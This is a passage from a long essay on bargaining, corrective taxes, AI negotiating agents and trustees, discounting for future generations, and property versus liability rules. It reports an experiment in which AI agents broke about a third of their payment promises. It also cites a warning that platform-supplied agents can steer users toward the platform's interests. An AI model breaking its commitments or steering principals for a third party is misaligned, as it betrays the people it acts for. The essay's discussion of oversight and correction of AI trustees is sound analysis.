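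### A street of a hundred

*Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies decisions that need everyone's agreement. If each person's value for a plan is private and unrelated to the others' values, the chance that the group agrees to a worthwhile plan falls towards zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everybody knows that the plan is worthwhile.

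Suppose a company wants to run a night route past a street where every resident has a right to quiet. Each resident would lose either $1 or $3 a month, with equal odds, and only she knows which. The company would gain $2.50 a month per resident. With a hundred residents, the company would gain $250 a month and the residents would lose about $200.

But one claim among a hundred hardly affects whether the deal goes ahead, so a resident who would lose $1 does better by claiming $3. If everyone does this, the claims total $300 and the company gives up. The last column below shows the highest chance of agreement on a worthwhile route that any bargaining rules could achieve, if no resident expects to lose by taking part and the company doesn't lose money on average.

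| Residents | Chance that the route is worthwhile | Highest chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 95% | 49% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | under 2% |

The outlook is better if people's losses are related, as they may be when everyone breathes the same fumes. *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that a mediator can then check each claim against the others, and that a large group can reach the efficient outcome. But in the cheapest version of the scheme, people with high losses are paid only if everyone reports a high loss. A resident who loses $3 would usually get nothing but would have a tiny chance of a very large sum, a gamble few families would accept.

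### The bargaining club

Krier proposes bargaining clubs to deal with residents who hold out for absurd sums. Each member privately enters the least they would accept, and software combines the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the other side accepts, every member gets the same price. Krier argues that members then do best by answering honestly, because exaggerating might prevent the deal and wouldn't increase anyone's payment.

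Whether this works depends on how the software sets the common price:

- It could choose a price that satisfies every member. On the street of a hundred, one resident who would lose $3 is enough to raise everybody's price to $3, which costs the company $300, so the deal fails.
- It could pay everyone the average claim. If claims were honest, this would be about $2, and members who lose $3 would be $1 worse off. They would have reason to leave the club or exaggerate.
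- It could fix the price in advance at, say, $2.20. Nobody would then gain by lying, but anyone who would lose $3 would refuse.

So the club can't combine honest claims, a right of refusal and reliable agreement, at least when members' losses are unrelated. If the town removed the right of refusal and set the payment at $2.20, the route would go ahead. The company would keep $30 and the residents would gain about $20 overall, though half of them would each be 80 cents worse off. This would be more like a corrective tax whose revenue goes to the victims than a private bargain.

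Krier also suggests charging people a percentage of whatever price they claim. Suppose deals go ahead half the time, whatever any one person claims. Each extra dollar claimed then brings in 50 cents on average, so a fee of 50 cents per dollar removes the incentive to exaggerate. A lower fee leaves some of that incentive, and a higher one makes people claim too little. The fee is also hard on people whose losses are truly large. A family that honestly claimed $100 a month for its child's asthma would pay $50 a month to keep its right to clean air.

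Another of Krier's proposals would require a group that blocks a project to compensate everyone who loses by its refusal. Those people would then have a reason to exaggerate their losses. Residents also would not really have a right to refuse, because they would have to pay whenever they did.

### Experiments with bargaining agents

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a trade between two people affects a third. In the experiment, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, and the chips were worth different amounts to each player. On each turn, one player proposed a swap to the other two. If both accepted, the software picked one at random. Every swap changed what the two traders held, and therefore what the third player could get later.

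Each group played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An advisor suggested moves, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate acted without asking. Gemini 2.5 Flash powered all three, and players could ignore it. In an earlier study, groups without AI had achieved about 54% of the highest possible gains. Access to the delegate added about 8 percentage points, compared with 3 for the coach and less than 1 for the advisor. Even the delegate's effect was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

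Players who made all their own offers in the delegate games gained about 22% more than players in the earlier study. This suggests that agents can help people who don't use them, but the evidence is weak because the result wasn't significant after correction either, and people who turned down the delegate may have been better at the game. These players could also accept or reject trades, which a sleeping resident can't do.

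*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested enforcement. Two copies of the same model each had to cross a board of coloured squares, paying one chip of the matching colour per square. On many boards, one or both needed chips that only the other had. The researchers ran six models on 80 boards. When agents only promised to pay for each other's moves, they broke 32% of their promises on average, with rates from 1% to 94% across models.

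The agents could also negotiate a contract before moving. When software enforced its terms automatically, their joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where only one player needed help, that player scored 68% more on average, and the stronger player's score didn't change significantly.

Vague contracts led to worse results than having no contract. On boards where each player needed the other, both finished 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with an automatic contract, and 46% when another model had to interpret the agreement from the players' conversation. Agents seem to have relied too heavily on incomplete agreements, and they made fewer of the extra trades they needed. The models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, are no longer among the best, so newer ones may do better.

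These results support automatic enforcement of precise terms, such as a fee for each truck. They don't show how outsiders would fare, because the game has only two players and their contracts can't harm anyone else.

### People whom bargaining misses

**People who refuse an agent.** A household without an agent broadcasts no price, and a truck's agent may treat that as a price of zero. Traffic avoiding the neighbours' prices would then go past this household instead. This could affect many people, since 21% of participants surveyed by Zhu and colleagues said they would want no AI help in future games. The town could prevent the problem by applying a default price, such as the street's average, to any household that doesn't set one.

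**Children.** In Krier's example, the parents' agent speaks for a child with asthma. But the parents receive the fee for fumes that the child breathes, and parents who are short of money may accept too little. Courts sometimes appoint a separate guardian when a child's interests conflict with the parents'. A child could similarly have a separate agent, with the fees paid into an account the parents can't use.

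**Some people don't know that they are affected.** Krier borrows the phrase "unconscious blob" from the columnist Janan Ganesh to describe people who lose without noticing, such as those who would have rented flats that nobody was allowed to build. Suppose a blocked building would have saved a hundred tenants $50 a month each. If 2,000 people are looking for a flat, each had a 5% chance of getting one there and has lost $2.50 a month on average. An agent could work this out and tell its principal. But if the 2,000 tried to buy out the objectors, each would do best by letting the others pay, as in the street of a hundred. And an agent can't report a harm that nobody has discovered, such as illness that exhaust fumes will cause in twenty years.

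In *Project Deal*, people with the weaker model got worse prices without noticing. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents could negotiate far more often than people do, so such disadvantages may add up. Krier expects good agents to become cheap, noting that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, but this may not hold for bargaining. If an agent performs better with more computing power, Shahidi and colleagues argue, its price may rise with the stakes, although the benefit of extra computing should eventually shrink. A free public agent might then be good enough for a parking dispute but lose to a property developer's agent. A fixed fee avoids this problem because a better negotiator can't lower it.

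### A trustee, an advocate, a default fee or a vote

There are several ways to protect people who can't bargain for themselves. A trustee agent acts for one particular person. A public advocate is an office that speaks for a whole group. A default entitlement gives everyone a right without requiring them to act, for example by charging every truck a fee. A vote lets the group decide.

Suppose ten households share a street, and the noise and fumes of a night delivery do $5 of harm. A child with asthma in one household bears $4.10 of this, and each of the other nine households loses 10 cents. The delivery is worth $2 to the buyer and courier, who offer each household 15 cents.

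| Arrangement | What happens | Total welfare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote by household | Nine households accept, and the van comes | −$3 | Ignores how much each person loses |
| Trustee for the child, who can refuse | The trustee refuses, and the van stays away | $0 | May misjudge what the child needs |
| Public advocate who knows about the child | The advocate refuses, and the van stays away | $0 | May not know about the child |
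| Default fee of $5 | The van stays away | $0 | Will be wrong on other streets |

If the advocate relied on a city-wide average of $1 of harm per delivery, it would accept the offer of $1.50. A default fee based on the same average would also let the van through. An advocate would be better at finding harms that no household would notice, such as an increase in asthma across a district. But it would have to weigh its clients' interests against one another, since some may want parcels at night.

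The town could combine these approaches. A default fee would protect everyone from the start, including people who have refused an agent or never heard of the scheme. A trustee with evidence, such as a doctor's letter, could then ask for a higher fee on behalf of someone unusually vulnerable. Two neighbours could still bargain for something better than the default, since private information hinders bargaining much less between two people than among a hundred. A vote suits questions where people have similar stakes or don't want money to decide, though it wouldn't have helped the child, who can't vote.

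### Who instructs and corrects the trustee

Shahidi and colleagues say an agent may not know what its principal wants, because the principal can't spell out every preference and the agent may misunderstand the ones it hears. A good agent should therefore learn when to stop and ask, but a trustee for a baby or for someone with advanced dementia has no principal who can answer.

Everyone else who might give the instructions has their own interests. The child's parents may want the money. The town may want couriers to operate cheaply, and the company that supplies the trustee may also supply the couriers' agents. Shahidi and colleagues warn that agents provided by a platform can steer people towards what suits the platform. It would be safer for a court or an independent public body to write the instructions, publish them and keep them narrow. For example, the instructions could forbid the trustee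 to accept a payment lower than the estimated harm or to allow more than two night deliveries a week. Narrow instructions will sometimes block a deal that would have helped the child, but it is easier to check whether a trustee has followed them.

Zhu and colleagues suggest a "veto window" for agents that act on their own. The agent posts its planned deal and the reasons for it, then goes ahead unless its principal objects in time. This could help a busy adult, but a baby can't object, so somebody else would need that power. That person couldn't read every deal, but could check a random sample against an air monitor and the child's medical records. If many of those deals had sold clean air for less than the harm to the child, the supplier could owe the child compensation, and the court could replace the trustee.

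The child should be able to take over at 18, read the full record and claim compensation for any bad deals the reviewer missed. But money paid at 18 won't repair lungs damaged by years of exhaust, so the reviewer needs to look for mistakes every few months while the child is young. People not yet born can't take over from a trustee who makes decisions before their birth.

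## Counting future people

People not yet born can't trade with us, sue us, vote, or dismiss whoever speaks for them. A child whose trustee sold clean air too cheaply can claim compensation after growing up, but somebody born in 2200 can't, because everyone who took the money will be dead. What we do now also affects which people will exist, so it is hard to say whom we harm. A government that wants to charge for that harm anyway has to decide how much a loss in the distant future counts today.

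### The Ramsey rule

Preventing a $1 million loss in 200 years is worth about $19,000 today at a discount rate of 2% a year, and about $58 at 5%. Economists often derive the rate from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who wrote about saving in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

- r is the discount rate, the yearly fall in the value placed on a dollar of consumption.
- δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference. It makes a person's well-being count for less merely because it comes later.
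- g is the growth rate of average consumption per person.
- η (eta) is the exponent from the income weights for Hill Street and Mill Street, and is higher for someone who cares more about equality.

If consumption grows by 2% a year, people will be twice as rich in 35 years. An extra dollar will then matter half as much if η = 1. If η = 2, it will matter a quarter as much, a fall of about 4% a year. If our descendants turn out poorer than we are, g is negative and this part of the formula gives their losses more weight.

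### Stern against Nordhaus

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern published a review for the British government that called for rapid cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2006) replied that this advice depended decisively on a discount rate near zero. In his own models, it was better to start slowly. *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves's survey of the debate, gives the inputs each of them used.

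| | δ | η | g | Discount rate | $1 million in 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern (2007) | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $62,000 |
| Nordhaus (2008) | 1% | 2 | 2% | 5% | $58 |

Stern thought that well-being matters equally whenever it occurs. His δ of 0.1% allows for the chance that humanity dies out for some unrelated reason. Nordhaus thought that the discount rate should match investment returns, which he cited as around 6%. He argued that even if returns were only 4%, Stern's values for η and growth would imply a δ of 2.7%.

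One argument for using market returns as the discount rate is that $58 invested at 5% grows to $1 million in 200 years, so we shouldn't spend $19,000 now to prevent a loss that $58 would pay for. Greaves replies that this confuses two comparisons. If Stern's rate is right, a project that returns 3% is better than spending the money on ourselves, but it is still worse than a project that returns 5%. The 5% project helps our descendants only if somebody invests the $58 and every government for 200 years leaves the fund alone. Market returns also leave out harm to third parties, so a coal plant can return 5% to its owners and much less to society.

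Nordhaus also accused Stern of imposing his own ethics on the world, arguing that people's saving already shows how they weigh the future. Greaves answers that people's impatience about their own old age is no evidence of how a government should treat other people's lives. She also quotes Pigou, who called government the "trustee for unborn generations as well as for its present citizens". I think the objection has a deeper flaw.

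 Only people alive today lend and borrow, so a market interest rate leaves out future people in the same way that participant surplus does.

Growth accounts for most of Nordhaus's discount. At 2% a year, people in 200 years will be about 52 times as rich as we are, and with η = 2 an extra dollar will matter less than a two-thousandth as much to them. But a farmer in a poor country whose land floods may be poorer than that average. If they are no richer than people today, the growth term is zero, and the $1 million loss counts as about $820,000 with Stern's δ and $137,000 with Nordhaus's. Tarsney's *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?* concludes that over such long periods a discount rate is at best a poor proxy for what matters morally.

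### Does a later life count for less?

Ramsey called discounting later well-being "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weakness of the imagination. At a δ of 1%, one death today counts as much as seven deaths 200 years from now.

The philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen argued in 1992 that people who discount for time usually have something else in mind, such as uncertainty or growth. Those reasons don't increase steadily with the date, so an analysis should count each directly. Some people compare δ to the extra care we may give our own families. Parfit accepted that this comparison might justify giving our children more benefits, but not seriously harming strangers. His reply matters here because a corrective tax deals with harm to others.

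John Broome, a philosopher and economist, raises a consistency problem. If δ applies to the past as well, deaths in 1826 were worse than deaths now, which is absurd. If it applies only to the future, our judgments change as time passes. Suppose officials use a δ of 2% and can save either 10 lives in 50 years or 20 lives in 100 years. They choose the 10, even though they can foresee that officials using the same method a century from now will weight all these lives equally and regret the choice.

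Kenneth Arrow gave the best-known argument against a δ of zero. Under some plausible assumptions, it would require people to save more than two thirds of their income for descendants who will be richer anyway. Some economists respond by raising η, which reduces the duty to save for richer people without giving anyone less weight for being born later. Cowen and Parfit respond that a future person's well-being can be just as valuable as ours without our having a duty to maximise the total. Arrow's objection also has less force against a carbon charge, which requires people to pay for damage rather than give up most of their income.

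### When nobody knows the right rate

In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) showed that uncertainty about the discount rate is a reason to use a lower rate for distant losses. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. A $1 million loss in 200 years is then worth either $137,000 or $58 today, an average of about $68,000. Discounting at the average rate of 3% would give only $2,700. The high rate contributes almost nothing to the average value, which depends increasingly on the low rate as the loss gets further away.

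| Years until the loss | Single rate that gives the same average value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8% |
| 50 | 2.1% |
| 200 | 1.4% |
| 500 | 1.1% |

Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that averaging future values instead of present values reverses the result. A dollar invested for 200 years grows to about $7 at 1% or $17,300 at 5%. The average is about $8,650, which corresponds to a rate of 4.6%, and this rate rises as the period gets longer. Greaves reports that most economists in the debate now accept something like Weitzman's conclusion, though for different reasons. One reason is that extra money matters most in futures where returns and growth are low. If returns stay at 5% for two centuries, people will probably be so rich that an extra $1 million hardly matters to them.

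The British and French governments have adopted discount rates that fall as effects get further away in time. British guidance from 2003 used 2% for effects 126 to 200 years away, and French guidance from 2005 used 2% for everything more than 30 years away. This 2% rate is much closer to Stern's 1.4% than to Nordhaus's 5%.

### The non-identity problem

All of this assumes that there is somebody whom the loss harms. Parfit imagined a community that can either conserve its resources or use them up, which makes life a little better for a while and much worse later. The argument that this wrongs nobody goes as follows:

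1. Each person grows from a particular egg and sperm. If your parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child.
2. A major policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After two centuries, hardly anyone alive would have existed under the other policy.
3. People born into the depleted world have harder lives, but their lives are still worth living.
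4. An act harms a person only if it makes that person worse off than they would otherwise have been.
5. Without the depletion these people would never have existed, so it does not harm them.
6. An act is wrong only if it harms somebody.

It follows that using up the resources does future people no wrong, which very few of us can believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* calls the last step the person-affecting intuition. The responsible choice would not improve the lives of the people in the depleted world. It would replace them with different, better-off people. (Small acts can have the same effect. A van that wakes a couple at two in the morning may change which child they have.)

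Suppose that 1,000 people will live in a valley in 2226 whatever we do. If we conserve, each will have $50,000 a year, and if we don't, a different 1,000 people will each have $40,000. A tax on marginal harm can charge for the $10 million a year difference if harm means a fall in total welfare. The Ramsey rule already works this way, since it adds up the well-being of whoever is alive at each date. If harm has to be harm to a particular person, the tax would be zero, because nobody in the valley would be $10,000 poorer than they would otherwise have been. Liability is harder to apply because a court normally asks whether the claimant would have been better off without the defendant's act, and a power company could answer that she would not have been born.

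The problem's premises also do not apply to people who are already alive, and today's emissions will harm many of them.

Judging outcomes by total welfare can favor a larger but worse-off population when a policy changes how many people there are. For example, 100 billion people with a well-being of 9 have a higher total than ten billion with a well-being of 80. By the same reasoning, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one that flourished, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. In *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, Parfit (2017) tried to avoid this conclusion with a principle that counts both the total benefit to people and how much each person benefits. Causing someone to exist can count as a benefit on this view, so each person in the better-off population gains more from existing than each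 person in the worse-off one would.

Other philosophers revise the idea of harm. Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman argue that we can harm people by causing them pain or illness, even if they would not otherwise have existed. This would support a charge for asthma or unsafe water in 2226. But every life includes some pain, so defenders of this view have to explain why having a child is usually acceptable. Caspar Hare suggests caring about people under a description, such as "the residents of the valley in 2226". We can make those residents worse off, whoever they turn out to be, much as a safety officer can make next year's passengers safer without knowing their names. David Boonin accepts the conclusion that depletion wrongs nobody. The total-welfare reply seems the most useful to a tax authority, at least where a policy hardly affects population size, because it gives a figure to charge.

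### Experiments with later generations

Hauser, Rand and colleagues, in *Cooperating with the future*, gave groups of five people a pool of 100 units. Each person could take up to 20. If the group together took 50 or fewer, the pool refilled for the next group, but if it took more, every later group got nothing. After each group there was an 80% chance of another.

When people chose individually, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10 units, but only 4 of the 18 pools meant for a second group survived the first, and none lasted to the fourth. The researchers then had each group vote and gave everyone the median amount. If three people choose 10 units and two choose 20, they use 70 units when choosing individually but only 50 under the vote, because everyone gets the median of 10. All 20 pools survived under this rule.

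The vote had to bind everyone to preserve most pools. In simulations based on people's choices, 84% of pools lasted 15 generations when the vote bound all five members, compared with 1.5% when it bound only three.

Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, repeated the game with a limit of 40 units. Groups refilled the pool 87.5% of the time with voting and 16.7% without. When people knew only that the limit was between 30 and 50, the figures were 84.6% and 23.1%. But no bonus could exceed $1, and voters who would lose their jobs under a climate policy might be less generous.

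Testori and Lo Iacono (2026), in *When money is not enough*, found that telling people a later group would inherit their pool made them about 21 percentage points more likely to leave enough for that group. A payment for choosing the sustainable option had no significant effect by itself. This is weak evidence against corrective charges, because the payment was too small to make the sustainable option the more profitable one. It raised that option's reward from 5% of the pool to the equivalent of 6.7%, while the unsustainable option still paid 11%.

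Voting depends on the goodwill of people alive now. In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) tested the effect of having someone speak for future people. Groups of three students in Japan chose between sharing 3,600 yen and sharing 2,700 yen. Taking the larger sum cut both amounts by 900 yen for the next group. Without a speaker, 7 of 25 groups (28%) chose the smaller sum. When one member was told to negotiate for later groups, 21 of 35 groups (60%) chose it, although this left the speaker with less money too. The other two members also became more likely to favour the smaller sum.

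The 60 groups came from only 12 chains, and each group could see what earlier ones had chosen, so they provide weaker evidence than 60 independent groups would. Kamijo and colleagues add that Japanese students may have felt pressure to do what the professors seemed to want. Japan SPOTLIGHT describes a similar concern about a study of long-term fiscal policy. Support for one plan reached 87.7% in groups with a speaker for the future, but people tended to move towards the majority, which suggests peer pressure. Saijo (2019), in *Future Design*, traces the method's first practical use to the town of Yahaba, and Hara, Naya and colleagues (2023) tried it with residents and officials on an environmental plan for the city of Suita.

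### Commissioners and committees

Several countries have given future people a permanent voice.

| Institution | Powers | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Wales: Future Generations Commissioner, since 2016 | Reviews public bodies, which must follow its recommendations or explain why not | Opposed a motorway near Newport that the government cancelled in 2019 |
| Finland: parliamentary Committee for the Future, since 1993 | Answers the government's report on the future and advises other committees | Permanent since 2000, but rarely handles bills |
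| Israel: Commission for Future Generations, 2001–2006 | Could ask for time to comment on bills, which delayed them | Parliament did not replace the first commissioner |
| Hungary: Commissioner for Future Generations, 2008–2011 | Could investigate complaints and take part in court cases | Became a deputy to a general ombudsman, with weaker powers |

The Welsh commissioner has the stronger position of the two surviving institutions because public bodies have to answer the commissioner in writing. But the commissioner can't veto decisions or impose fines, and the motorway's cost was a major reason for cancelling it, so the office doesn't deserve all the credit. The Finnish committee's advantage is that its 17 members are legislators, who can use what they learn when voting on other matters. But they also answer to present voters. Balmford and colleagues cite an experiment in which elected representatives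 made cooperation worse because they decided on behalf of their own electorate.

The two offices that could obstruct a government lost their independence or disappeared within about five years. Four cases are weak evidence, and Hungary was reorganising all its ombudsmen at the time. Still, governments can usually abolish an office that restrains them, and the future people it protects can't object.

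### An AI trustee for people not yet born

An AI trustee could read every planning application and bid in every permit auction for people who don't exist yet, but someone would first have to give it an objective. It can't ask the people it represents what they want, and *Rethinking Future Generations* criticises human speakers for assuming that future people will want what we want. A trustee told to maximise future welfare would need a discount rate and a view about population size. It would pay up to $62,000 to prevent the $1 million loss at Stern's rate and up to $58 at Nordhaus's, so whoever set the rate would determine most of its decisions.

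Narrower instructions would avoid some of this. The trustee could protect things that almost any future person will need, such as clean water and a stable climate, and oppose irreversible damage. It would also need authority, because persuasion may not be enough. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) sent US parents letters that an AI had written in the voice of a future person, in some cases the parent's own child. The letters increased empathy but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations. If the trustee could bind only some companies, the others could use up whatever it saved, as the two free members did in Hauser and colleagues' game.

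A court or an independent commission could check whether the trustee had followed its instructions, and the legislature could revise those instructions in public every few years. Such revisions would let present voters weaken a trustee that cost them money, but a trustee nobody could correct would be worse, since its instructions may be wrong. Reviewers could compare its ten-year forecasts with what happened, but they could not test its forecasts for 2226.

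## Rights that a payment should not override

For some harms, a corrective tax may be too weak a protection, because it doesn't require the consent of the people harmed. Once the courier has paid $4, the van may come, whatever the people on the street think of the price. With climate damage, nobody can even ask people born in 2226 what they would accept.

### Consent, damages or no sale at all

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, use the word "entitlement" for anything the law gives a person a right to, such as quiet or clean air. They describe three ways to protect one:

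- Under a property rule, others can take it only if the holder agrees to a price.
- Under a liability rule, anyone can take it by paying a value that a court or another public body sets.
- Under a rule of inalienability, the holder can't sell it, even to a willing buyer.

Suppose the residents have a right to quiet and would want $12 to give up one night of it. A court values the loss at $5, the amount the residents would pay to keep the van away.

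| Rule | Delivery worth $8 to buyer and courier | Delivery worth $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The van stays away | The van comes if the two sides settle between $12 and $20 |
| Liability | The van comes, and residents end up $7 short | The van comes, and residents end up $7 short |
| Inalienability | The van stays away | The van stays away |

A corrective tax resembles the liability rule, except that the town keeps the money. Calabresi and Melamed also describe the reverse of the liability rule, in which the courier has a right to drive but the residents can stop him by paying for his loss.

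The law often protects the same thing in several ways. A buyer needs the homeowner's consent, the government can take the house for a road if it pays compensation, and a drunk owner can't validly sell it.

### Winners who could pay but don't

Now suppose the residents would accept $5 for the night and the delivery is worth $8.

| What happens | Residents | Buyer and courier | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
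| The residents agree to $6 | +$1 | +$2 | +$3 |
| A court awards them $5 | $0 | +$3 | +$3 |
| Nobody pays them | −$5 | +$8 | +$3 |

Total welfare is the same in every row, so it can't show whether the residents agreed to the delivery or received anything for it. The last row passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who proposed versions of it in 1939. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually do so. Calabresi and Melamed define economic efficiency in much the same way.

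Someone's entitlement can be taken without their consent even when they are compensated. *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) explains that under a liability rule, people who value an entitlement more highly than its holder does can compel its transfer and pay damages.

Defenders of the Kaldor-Hicks test reply that a town makes hundreds of such decisions, and most people will gain more from them than they lose. That is plausible if the losses fall on different people over time. But an agent that always looks for the cheapest route may choose the same street every night, so the same residents would keep bearing the losses.

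### The case against relying on prices

A charge lets anyone who can afford it cause the harm. The revenue may not reach the people harmed, and could instead pay for a bridge on the other side of town. If the charge is based on what residents would pay to avoid the harm, it is lower on streets where people have less money, which steers vans there. Payment also cannot make up for some losses, such as death.

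Calabresi and Melamed explain why the law charges a thief more than the value of what he took. One reason is that most thieves expect to get away with it some of the time, but Calabresi and Melamed would want a higher penalty even if the police caught every thief. A court can only estimate what something is worth to its owner, so a thief's willingness to pay that estimate doesn't prove that he values it more than the owner does. If he owed only the estimate, anyone could take another person's belongings at the court's price without the owner's consent. A higher penalty gives people a reason to ask the owner first.

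Calabresi and Melamed make an exception for road accidents because a driver can't negotiate in advance with everyone he might hit. AI agents could narrow that exception. If a courier's agent can contact every household on a street for a few cents, lack of time to ask becomes a poor excuse. This strengthens the case for property rules only if they work better when bargaining is cheap, as Calabresi and Melamed thought. *Optional Law in Property* reports that many later articles dispute that view.

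### The day-care fine

A charge can also change how people think about what they are doing. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay if parents were late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for arriving at least ten minutes late, while the other four continued without one. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

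| Average late pick-ups per centre each week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations, and the data don't show which is right. Parents may have felt that they shouldn't take advantage of a patient teacher, until the fine made her time seem like something they could buy. Or they may have worried about an unknown penalty, such as losing their child's place, and concluded from the fine that nothing worse would happen.

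The fine was also small. A babysitter in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so the fine was about the price of half an hour of babysitting. It went to the centre's owner, and the teacher who stayed late got nothing extra. More lateness isn't necessarily inefficient, since some parents may have valued the time highly, but the fine was probably too small to cover the teachers' extra time.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein doubted that the study had gone as described. In a passage that Econlib quotes from his *Discussion of 'Behavioral Economics'* (2005), he complains that nobody checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. His criticism is fair, but random errors would not explain why recorded lateness doubled only in the centres with a fine. More careful recording in those centres might explain it, although the numbers should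 then probably have fallen when the fine ended.

Other evidence points the opposite way. In a later online survey that described the day-care situation, people said a fine would make them less likely to be late. People may not predict their own behaviour well, but a French town got a similar result with real parents. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that Asnières-sur-Seine introduced a penalty in its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had first consulted parents and explained how lateness affected the staff. The penalty rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child in extreme cases. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how much of the fall the penalty caused, or which feature mattered most.

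A small charge can weaken voluntary restraint, though it doesn't always. Even if an AI agent feels no guilt, a fee may ease the guilt of its principal. Someone who would have told the agent never to book a delivery at two in the morning may allow it once there is an official $4 fee.

### Why limits have a price too

Supporters of pricing point out that nothing is free of risk. If each van trip has a 1-in-30-million chance of killing someone, a rule against any risk to life would ban all vans. If each trip brings a gain of $2, the ban would give up $60 million of benefits for each life it saved. If safer road junctions save one life for every $9 million spent, the same sum could save six.

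A rigid limit can even cause more deaths than it prevents. Suppose a van delivering 20 parcels has a 1-in-30-million chance of killing somebody. If the limit stopped the van, 20 people would drive to a shop instead, each with a 1-in-100-million chance of killing somebody on the way. Their combined risk would be 1 in 5 million, six times the van's.

These are good arguments against banning tiny risks that everyone shares and benefits from. They are weaker when the people on one street bear the risk every night while the people on another receive the parcels.

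Strict rights can also block changes that everybody would accept, as with the night route past a hundred residents. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, a thousand people each own a plot that they value at $8,000, and a park on the land would be worth $10 million to the nearby town. Owners could block the park by holding out for more money. Compulsory purchase at a set price prevents this, but it may underpay an owner who is attached to her land.

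In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), Amartya Sen proved that no rule for social choice can always respect both unanimous preferences and even a small sphere of personal freedom for at least two people. Econlib explains his example, in which two men, Prude and Lewd, disagree about who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
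|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

1. Prude has the right to decide whether he reads the book. He would rather that nobody did, so "nobody" beats "Prude".
2. Lewd has the same right over his own reading, so "Lewd" beats "nobody".
3. Both men would rather that Prude read it than Lewd, so "Prude" beats "Lewd".

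Every outcome is ranked below another. If Prude and Lewd simply use their rights, Lewd reads the book, although both would prefer that Prude read it. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* (List, 2004) shows that Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom has a version of the same problem.

Pedro Schwartz replies in the Econlib essay that property and trade resolve the paradox. If Lewd owned the only copy, he could sell it to Prude, who would lock it away. Trade helps when people can sell what they have a right to, but not when the right is inalienable. A contract that required Prude to read the book would also need somebody to watch him read. Software agents could find and monitor such deals with little effort, so a market that carries out every trade both sides accept may end up policing people's private lives.

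### Four cases

A delivery van at nine in the evening might do $1 of harm, spread over ten households that recover by morning. A charge is enough in this case, because a right of consent would let any household block a useful delivery over a 10-cent loss, and a ban would prevent even deliveries worth more than $1. Waking the same people night after night is more serious because it can make them ill, so the town might also limit how often it happens.

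A pollution charge alone does not adequately protect people in a poor district if it is based on what they would pay to avoid the harm. Suppose a filter costs $2 million a year and prevents illness that people in a rich district would pay $4 million to avoid, while people in a poor district would pay only $1 million. A plant charged these amounts would install the filter if it were in the rich district but keep polluting if it were in the poor one. Krier notes that a polluter is more likely to get away with building in a Brazilian favela than in the Hamptons, a wealthy area near New York. He proposes that the agents of 10,000 residents jointly demand a single price, but they may settle for too little, like the poor farmer who sells the right to pollute his land. A limit on the pollution in anyone's air would require the filter in both districts.

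Such a limit can hurt poor people too. Calabresi and Melamed describe a factory that burns cheap coal next to a wealthy neighbourhood, employs low-paid workers and sells mainly to the poor. If the coal were banned, the workers could lose their jobs. Calabresi and Melamed suggest letting the homeowners insist on cleaner coal if they cover the factory's extra cost. Residents of a poor district couldn't afford that, so the government might have to help pay for a filter if the plant would otherwise close.

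The sale of data about a non-user is harder to regulate. Damages are of little use to Anna's flatmate Cleo if she never finds out about the sale, and a veto for everyone affected could block valuable research. A narrower limit could cover sensitive facts about identifiable people.

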